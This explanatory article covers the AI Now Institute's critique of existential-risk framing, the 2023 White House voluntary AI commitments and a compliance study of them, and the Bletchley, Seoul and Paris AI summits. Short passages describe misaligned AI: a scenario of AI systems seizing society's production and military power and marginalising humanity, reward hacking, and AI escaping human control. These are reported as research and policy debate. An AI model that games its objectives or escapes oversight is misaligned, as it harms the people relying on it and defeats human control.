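# The AI Now Institute's critique of existential-risk framing, AI safety institutes and voluntary commitments

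## What is the AI Now Institute, and what was it answering in 2023?

The AI Now Institute is a nonprofit research group in New York that studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society and how much power AI companies hold. Since 2023 it has also criticized the summits, company promises and government testing bodies that make up AI safety policy for the most advanced models. Broadly, it argues that the officials who make this policy overlook people AI already harms and give the companies too much say.

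Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the institute at New York University, which celebrated the launch on November 15, 2017. According to *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, an announcement from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, Crawford was also a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker had founded and led a research group at Google. Six of the university's schools supported the project, and the American Civil Liberties Union joined as a partner. The founders planned to work on civil rights, biased data, safety and infrastructure, and labor and automation. At the time, Crawford spoke of AI's "extraordinary potential upsides" and of a chance to steer its use for good.

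The AI Now Institute says on its website that it has operated in its present form, as an independent organization, since mid-2022. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are its co-executive directors. Heidy Khlaaf is its chief AI scientist, and Whittaker, now president of the Signal Foundation, remains its chief advisor. The institute does not currently accept money from corporate donors, including tech companies. Foundations fund its work, mostly through grants that aren't tied to particular projects, and the institute says it does not let any funder dictate its research or findings.

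The AI Now Institute's tone has hardened since the launch. *Artificial Power*, its main report of 2025, says that fighting "tech oligarchy" means "rejecting the current industry trajectory around large scale AI". Much of the institute's work now takes place in front of politicians. It lists Kak's testimony to a House committee in May 2025, against a ten-year ban on state AI enforcement, and Myers West's to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. In October 2026 it co-hosted a "People's AI Assembly" in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani spoke.

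### Existential risk, present harms and frontier AI

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For example, people could survive but lose control of their future for good. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), a *Time* essay by two researchers who take the risk seriously, described one way it could happen. Companies under competitive pressure keep replacing costly human labor with AI systems until the systems control much of society's production, management and military power. If those systems pursue goals at odds with humanity's, people could end up marginalized or extinct.

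Present harms are harms from AI already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, wrongful denial of services and worse working conditions. Brauner and Chan give the example of the Dutch tax administration, which relied on AI-generated risk profiles to wrongly accuse families of fraud and demanded large sums back from them. Tens of thousands of families fell into poverty. Civil society groups at a British AI summit in November 2023 pointed to other harms, from software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometric systems in migration, security and education. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, published their statement as the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023).

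Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In March 2023 the obvious example was GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The term refers to a model's general ability, whatever it is used for. The Dutch fraud profiles came from nothing like a frontier model. Much of the dispute starts from the fact that rules covering only frontier models would have done nothing for those families.

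### Two groups of worried researchers

People who study the dangers of AI have mostly worked in two fields. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it, while AI ethics researchers study how algorithms affect the people subject to them. AI Now developed alongside AI ethics.

AI safety and AI ethics have different origins. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine much smarter than people could end human history. Engineers later turned this worry into technical problems such as "reward hacking", where a system earns a high score in a way its designers never wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, also shaped AI safety and treated existential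 risk as a moral priority. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it gained momentum once deployed AI systems began to cause visible, documented harm.

One case shows how AI safety and ethics researchers tend to think differently. An American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm discriminated against Black patients because it used past spending to estimate need, and hospitals had historically spent less on them. A safety researcher will tend to see a badly specified objective. An ethics researcher will tend to see a machine repeating an old injustice, and will ask who picked the objective and who had no say in it. Brauner and Chan, who cite the case, think both readings lead to the same root causes: nobody knows how to build AI that reliably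 behaves as intended, and firms that rush to deploy it are accountable to too few people.

Each field also faces a persistent criticism. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", in which critics fault safety research for devoting talent, money and attention to remote disasters. Others make a "scoping argument" against ethics research, saying that calls for justice or inclusivity may be right but give engineers nothing definite to build.

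Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between the fields by sorting 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapping who had written with whom. About 83% of co-authorship ties joined authors in the same category, and just 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields. The sorting relies on keywords, though, and there is reason to doubt that the fields are entirely separate, because just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

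Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers on how far each engaged with the other field, and checked part of the scoring by hand. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright, though ethics papers did so more than four times as often as safety papers. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against caricaturing all safety researchers as caring mainly about the far future and all ethics researchers as denying that AI is capable of much.

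AI Now does not fit neatly into these categories either. Khlaaf, its chief scientist, bases her arguments on the standards and methods of professional risk assessment. In November 2026, the institute described her as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

### The events of 2023

The quarrel was mostly academic until 2023, when it reached heads of government in about eight months.

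It began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories were worried about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and loss of control of civilization. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. They also asked for new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm. The Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures by May 5.

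The AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* quotes Myers West, then AI Now's managing director, as saying that the letter's focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She thought the letter overlooked the likely dominance of Google and Microsoft, the threat to creative workers and the companies' habit of overselling their products.

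Other critics responded separately from AI Now. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of that paper's authors objected. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted the law to address exploited workers, taken data, synthetic media and concentrated power. By their account, the letter appeared on March 28, six days after the date it bears.

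On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the release that governments and industry also had to address immediate risks, such as malicious use and misinformation. Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, noted that most signatories were academics with no job in industry.

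Kak told *Nature* for its 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". Whittaker called the extinction warnings a "ghost story".

Policy followed within weeks, when the White House announced voluntary commitments on July 21. These are public promises to a government that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that seven companies signed up and that their promises included security testing by outside experts. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration presented the promises as a stopgap while it pushed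 Congress for laws.

On October 30 President Biden issued an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. AI Now's Kak praised its instruction that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, should consider rules to keep the AI market fair.

The British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later, on November 1. According to the government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the purpose was to find next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. About 150 people from governments, companies and universities attended, according to *UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity*, a review by the consultancy Forrester. The countries present agreed to a joint declaration on the first day. Britain and the United States also announced the first AI safety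 institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, usually without the power to block a release.

Vice President Kamala Harris had a different emphasis in a speech in London that week. *Politico* interpreted the speech as urging a focus on near-term risks, much as civil society groups had. *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from the British campaign group Connected by Data, cited that interpretation. Kak attended both days of the summit and quoted Harris approvingly on the second.

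Soon afterwards, Myers West and Kak complained in *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, that talk about AI was often "far removed from the realities" of its use. Their examples were the extinction statement and a warning by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that humanity could lose control of AI completely. They quoted Sunak a little unfairly. In the fuller quotation in *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans*, he limits the warning to "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and lists it after biochemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

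### What AI Now claimed

AI Now makes three claims in these reactions. The first is that frontier-risk framing leads politicians and journalists to dwell on hypothetical disasters and neglect harms that regulators could act on today. The second is that this framing invites industry to write the rules, because governments consult the executives who sound the alarm and accept their promises in place of law. The third, less familiar claim is about scale. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) told the summit that people were discussing AI as though ever larger models were inevitable, when the push for size favors the few companies that control the chips, cloud computing and data. On this view, a government that sets out to make giant models safe has already accepted that someone should build them. In 2025, the year of Khlaaf's report on weakened safety frameworks, AI Now added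 a fourth claim, that the AI field has changed the meaning of "safety".

None of the three claims from 2023 requires anyone to be lying, since a sincere warning can crowd out other news just as a cynical one can. A cruder accusation is that AI companies talk about extinction in order to advertise their products, bury bad news or get their smaller rivals banned. The blogger Scott Alexander set out to refute that accusation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). But AI Now has also made accusations about motive. Its *Artificial Power* accused companies of using "larger than life narratives" about artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, "to quell any form of interrogation and critique".

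## Were the White House voluntary commitments enough?

The commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 are a good test of AI Now's claim that governments accept promises in place of law. The Biden administration never said the promises were enough. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text the companies agreed to, describes them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", but AI Now doubted that they were a good first step.

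### What the companies promised

The companies made eight commitments:

1. To "red-team" their models, which means having insiders and outsiders attack them in search of faults. The faults include help with weapons or hacking, and societal risks such as bias.
2. To share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. To protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and disloyal staff.
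4. To reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. To develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognize AI-generated sound and images.
6. To report publicly on what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them, including effects on fairness and bias.
7. To prioritize research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. To build frontier AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

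Eight more companies joined the original seven in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the president's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, hosted them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

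A scope clause greatly narrowed the July commitments. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 given as examples of that frontier. The promises to test, secure and report on models therefore excluded every model already in use. They also excluded any later model weaker than the leaders of July 2023, so a company behind the frontier could have signed without ever releasing a model they covered. For the September group, the White House changed the wording to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The promises could then cover new models from companies behind the leaders, but they still exempted any model those companies had already released.

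The scope clause left out the cases that matter most to a critic concerned with present harms, such as the Dutch fraud profiles and the hospital algorithm. The seventh commitment comes closest to covering them. It mentions no particular models, so the clause doesn't limit it, but it mainly offers research.

### Kak's objections

Amba Kak of AI Now objected to the process as well as the commitments themselves. "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough," she said in July 2023, in comments posted on the institute's website. She wanted a much wider public debate, which she expected to raise issues that companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit to" because those issues might affect how they make money.

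In her view, the list covered problems "comfortable to business as usual". It left out competition and the discriminatory impact of AI systems. The companies had promised to research privacy and bias, but Kak replied that plenty of good research on both already existed and that "what we need is accountability".

Kak was right about competition, since none of the eight commitments concerns market power, mergers or access to chips and cloud computing. She was only partly right about discrimination, because the companies agreed to test new frontier models for bias and to report on fairness. But they didn't agree to act on what they found, so a company that discovers its model discriminates, and publishes the result, has kept its commitment. The introduction to the list mentions a duty to ensure that AI "does not promote bias and discrimination", but none of the numbered commitments requires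 it.

Other observers noticed different gaps. O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the companies or hold them to account. They quoted James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who said that history showed many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". According to *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, the announcement did not address whether companies should let anyone download their models, or how they should decide whether to release one.

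### The case for starting with promises

The main argument for voluntary commitments is speed. Lawyers at the American firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time to finalize. They thought the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" in the meantime and might serve as a framework for later government action. Voluntary commitments are also flexible, so companies can try different ways of meeting them and can follow one set of practices in countries with very different laws.

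GovAI was less sure, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". I think this is the most important question. It matters much less that the commitments started out voluntary if they make it easier to write laws later, but Kak's complaint becomes serious if they persuade politicians that the problem is under control.

The voluntary commitments were a stopgap that lasted longer than the Biden administration had hoped. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' promises remained in place. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) complained that discussions of AI safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Some states had meanwhile passed laws that make parts of such promises legally binding.

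### Did the companies keep their promises?

The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from the outside. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators by turning phrases from the White House text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has an insider threat detection program.

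Scoring all 16 companies took 480 judgments. Two authors made each judgment independently and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest until they settled on a score. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator asked. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The table lists OpenAI's score on each commitment beside the average for all 16 companies.

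| Commitment | Indicators | OpenAI's points | Average, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Model weight security | 3 | 2 | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 5 | 64% |
| Societal risk research | 4 | 3 | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 2 | 35% |
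| Total | 30 | 25 | 53% |

OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). It lost points because the scorers found no insider threat program, no account of its model's limitations or appropriate uses, no mention of a trust and safety team, and no program to help citizens understand AI as a whole. No company earned the point for such a program.

The average score for the security of model weights is 17% in the paper's abstract, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in the detailed scores, with ten at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets all three of its points by default in the detailed tables because it doesn't develop frontier models. Five other companies earned 8 of the 48 available points (17%), and Palantir's three raise the total to 11 (23%). The lower figure is more informative because Palantir did nothing to earn its points.

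Default points also inflate the best result, which was for watermarking, because companies whose models produce no sound or images received full marks. The eight companies whose models do produce them still averaged 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment.

The scores are least informative about the harms that concern AI Now. Wang and colleagues divided the seventh commitment, on societal risks, into questions about trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and children. None covers discrimination, although the commitment mentions it. Adobe's research on fairness earned no point because the scorers didn't count it as safety research. Meta earned the point on children for working with two child protection groups, although the scorers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers came to question whether commitments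 this vague are meaningful.

A zero in this study may mean only that a company did not disclose what it had done. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Anthropic, for instance, lost a point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not state that they restricted access to the weights.

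Earning a point doesn't show that the White House changed what a company did. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the September group scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would have wanted to advertise anyway.

The study does support Kak's demand for accountability. More than a year after the pledges, outsiders going through hundreds of documents often couldn't tell whether a company had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommend precise promises suited to each company's role, with public evidence of what each company did. They suggest companies could publish a report six months after signing. But Kak's main complaint was about what the list of commitments left out, which scores based on that list can't measure. A company could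 earn all 30 points while buying up its rivals and selling software that discriminates.

### From Washington to Seoul

The next round of promises was more specific about catastrophe. On May 21, 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. More organizations joined later.

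Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework describing which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. The companies were to set thresholds for intolerable risk in these frameworks, with advice from governments "as appropriate". If a company couldn't keep the risk below its threshold, it promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

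On paper, this last promise went much further than anything in the White House text, because keeping it could require a company to give up its next product. But it did not address the omissions Kak had identified. The Seoul commitments concern severe risks from frontier models, and the companies themselves set the thresholds.

Safety researchers welcomed the promises but didn't think they could replace law. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the British announcement, said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then a safety advisor to xAI, thought they helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. These reservations are more informative than the praise, which is expected in a government press release.

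Anthropic had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under its "if-then" commitments, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, but it describes a promise that took effort to keep and that Anthropic kept.

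The GovAI researchers Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. That is the best evidence that voluntary promises can prepare the way for law, as their defenders hoped in 2023.

The Seoul signatories had agreed to publish their frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), among the companies without one.

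### The pledges to pause

Anthropic's original policy promised to pause development and deployment of its models if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

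On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards for more capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported an executive's argument that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

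Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It now also publishes a list of safety goals, which it describes as nonbinding, and promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who followed Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of the policy, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

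Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean a costly delay. Still, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company will largely be assessing its own work. They also think that if no company can realistically be careful alone, as Anthropic reasons, then Anthropic ought to be pressing harder for regulation.

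Anthropic wasn't the only company to retreat. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026, and gave none of them more than a C+.

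The evidence is stronger for Anthropic, which announced its own change, than for the other three companies, where the institute's details come from a single reviewer's comments. The institute also has a stake in the matter because it organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the institute's reviewers are prominent advocates who share its concerns about advanced AI. The grades rest mainly on what companies choose to disclose. Even so, all four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise not to build or release a model with intolerable risks. As the British government summarized it, that promise had no exception for what competitors were doing.

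Some of the same companies have since spoken in favor of a joint pause. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The head of Google DeepMind has also said he would support a pause, but none of the three companies has offered to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute, all of these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that outsiders can verify.

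This history fits Kak's 2023 prediction fairly well. She expected companies to avoid promises that threatened their business, and the pledge to pause was probably the most expensive one they made. But companies did make that pledge, and Anthropic has kept costly safeguards that no law required when it introduced them. Competition explains the retreat at least as well as bad faith does. That explanation also supports binding rules, because a law would hold a company's rivals to the same standard.

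The index has its own gap, which Kak would recognize, in its section on current harms. The section relies heavily on benchmark tests, and one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment". The institute agreed that it probably understates the harm, and listed the concentration of power among the things benchmarks don't capture.

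## What did AI Now object to at the Bletchley summit?

AI Now objected to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 for much the same reason it objected to the White House commitments. In both cases, it thought officials had settled on a list of dangers that left out the power of the companies they were dealing with. The British government had invited the institute to Bletchley, so it could make this point in person.

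### The agenda and the guest list

Delegates spent most of the first day at eight roundtables. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, three dealt with dangers from frontier AI itself: misuse for biological or cyber attacks, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of human control. A fourth covered election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality, all in a single session. The other four covered what AI developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. On the second day, Rishi Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while his technology secretary met her foreign counterparts.

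So one table in eight was mainly about democracy, rights and fairness, and even that one dealt with frontier models.

In an introduction published before the summit, the UK government said it would focus on misuse and loss of control because these new dangers needed urgent international discussion. It did not want to "minimise" misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, and by individual countries. In Britain, that meant the work announced in a white paper on AI regulation.

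This is a sensible way to divide the work, provided someone does the domestic half. Internationally, the human rights lawyer Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, points to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, the first treaty on AI. But three years after Bletchley, Britain still had no dedicated AI law, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted an international agreement first. Older British laws still applied to AI, but critics' doubts that the domestic work would get done were reasonable.

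The guest list was more balanced than critics suggested. The UK government listed 46 academic and civil society organizations, 40 from industry and related fields, 27 governments besides its own, and seven multilateral bodies. The 46 included AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, and groups worried about catastrophe, such as the Center for AI Safety. But many were universities, and none was a trade union. Matt Clifford, who helped plan the summit, had said attendance was limited because the venue was small and the organizers wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). To hear from more people, officials also held events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy and others.

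The second day is harder to defend because so few civil society representatives took part. Amba Kak was one of only three, according to the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*.

### Kak's remarks on power

Kak used her time on November 2 to make what she called "one simple point" about "the dominance of a handful of private actors". She said a few companies had built up data, computing capacity, talent and money through a business model based on surveillance, and that regulators had let it happen by acting late. The push for larger models was now adding to the companies' lead. Nvidia had a near monopoly on the chips, Kak said, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the cloud, and big tech companies held proprietary datasets that nobody else could match.

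She thought this was bad for innovation, national security and democracy. She also warned of "single points of failure" in finance, a concern she attributed to the heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Bank of England. If many banks rely on the same model or cloud provider, one fault can affect all of them at once.

Her complaint that people at the summit treated ever larger models as inevitable was a little unfair to some of them. The roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) mention "a continuing debate" about how far to scale up AI and whether scaling is inevitable. Delegates at the roundtable on loss of control considered restrictions on frontier development, "or potentially even a pause", and those at the science roundtable warned against repeating the concentration of power seen with the internet. But the delegates discussing international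 cooperation did not include market power in their priorities for the next 12 months, which were a shared understanding of frontier AI, coordinated research and testing, and sharing the benefits more equally.

Kak also asked "safety for whom?" She wanted people to study AI systems where they are used, not only in laboratory tests, and to design them to protect the people they affect. She welcomed the companies' new promise of pre-deployment testing, though she had doubts about how independent the testers would be. She also asked what would happen to systems that were already public and affecting jobs and privacy.

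To support this, she cited a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris had given the day before at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) first described AI-made bioweapons and cyberattacks as threats to humanity's existence. She then applied the word "existential" to harms to individuals. When a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and about a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. Harris concluded that AI safety had to cover the "full spectrum of AI risk".

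If "existential" also covers any disaster in one person's life, as Harris's wording suggests, it no longer distinguishes the outcomes from which humanity can't recover. Still, Harris didn't play down the larger threats, which she said "demand global action". She argued for a wider definition of safety, and the summary of the summit's fourth roundtable takes a similarly broad view, describing frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

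### The open letter and the communiqué

Before the summit began, AI Now signed an open letter of protest to Sunak. More than 100 organizations and individuals published the letter on October 30, and Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced it for the campaign group Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group helped coordinate it. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists AI Now as a signatory, alongside Amnesty International and union federations representing tens of millions of workers.

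The signatories told Sunak that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. Computer Weekly quoted their examples of harms "felt in the here and now", such as being fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan based on postcode. The sharpest language, about an agenda of "future, apocalyptic risks", came from Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, not AI Now.

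AI Now also signed a more constructive document, the civil society communiqué that CDT and the other signatories issued on November 1, during the summit. The 12 signatories wanted governments to enforce existing laws, require independent testing at every stage of development and use, make companies liable for harm, and give regulators the power to impose sanctions. They also wanted research that informs policy to be free of industry influence, and they didn't want governments to delay protections while waiting for more research.

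The communiqué's best argument for people who care mainly about future catastrophe is that action on known harms is "the critical groundwork" for dealing with later ones, because a country without working regulators or liability rules will be badly prepared for anything worse. Support for this argument wasn't confined to AI Now's usual allies. The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired the roundtable on society.

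In their *Atlantic* essay that month, Myers West and Kak objected to the idea that AI's present harms are less serious than future ones. They pointed out that lives are at stake when an army uses AI to select targets, as the Israeli military has in Gaza. They also described courts and officials keeping people in custody because of algorithms that claim to predict crime, and employers using emotion-recognition software based on flawed science to choose recruits.

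### Why others valued the narrow focus

Defenders of the summit thought its narrow scope was a strength. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, praised the British government for giving the summit a precise subject while other international talks on AI were already under way, and called the summit "a substantive contribution" to global governance. Officials had been discussing bias at international bodies for years, but according to Rachovitsa, no high-level political process had dealt specifically with advanced models and their safety until Bletchley.

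Delegates in the loss-of-control discussion agreed that current models posed no existential risk, and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human control. But they saw too little evidence to rule out the possibility. If the danger is real, governments will need to prepare before the evidence is conclusive, which is a good reason to hold a separate meeting on it.

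The summit's results were also broader than its agenda. It led to an international scientific report on AI safety, written by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio. Rachovitsa lists bias, disruption to jobs, market concentration and single points of failure among the risks covered in the 2025 edition. The last two were also Kak's themes on the summit's second day.

AI Now later acknowledged an indirect benefit too. In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the essay that launched its *Reframing Impact* series, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote that Bletchley's emphasis on future risks "ended up spurring heated debate" about the need to return to existing harms.

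### From Seoul to Paris

Kak ended her remarks by saying she hoped the next summits, in Korea and France, would bring together a broader group and be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

The UK government's participants list for the May 2024 summit in Seoul, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has nine academic and civil society organizations, half as many as from industry. AI Now isn't one of them. The summit's main results were the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments and an agreement to link up the new AI safety institutes. Looking back, Deshmukh and colleagues thought that endorsing voluntary promises could "create the illusion of progress" and that the promises covered only "a narrow band of future-looking risks".

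Safety researchers weren't satisfied with the pace either. Just before the Seoul summit, Philip Torr, who co-wrote a paper with other AI experts, said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement that it was time to move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit for its February 2025 meeting in Paris. Its stated agenda was much closer to what AI Now wanted, with public interest AI and the future of work among the main themes. Kak and Sarah Myers West attended as delegates. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they strongly supported the French plan for decentralized and open AI built in the public interest. But they feared that the plan would fail unless governments also confronted a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants", and that the "false urgency" of an AI arms race would overshadow it.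 They wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all, and they objected to the prominence of military AI. They had little hope that the summit itself would deliver much of this.

In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, Birhane independently came to a similar view. She saw progress in the range of participants and topics, but thought the summit overlooked market concentration and corporate power.

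People worried about catastrophe were even more disappointed. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Euronews (2025) that the summit's declaration was weak and a step backwards. Britain and the United States refused to sign it.

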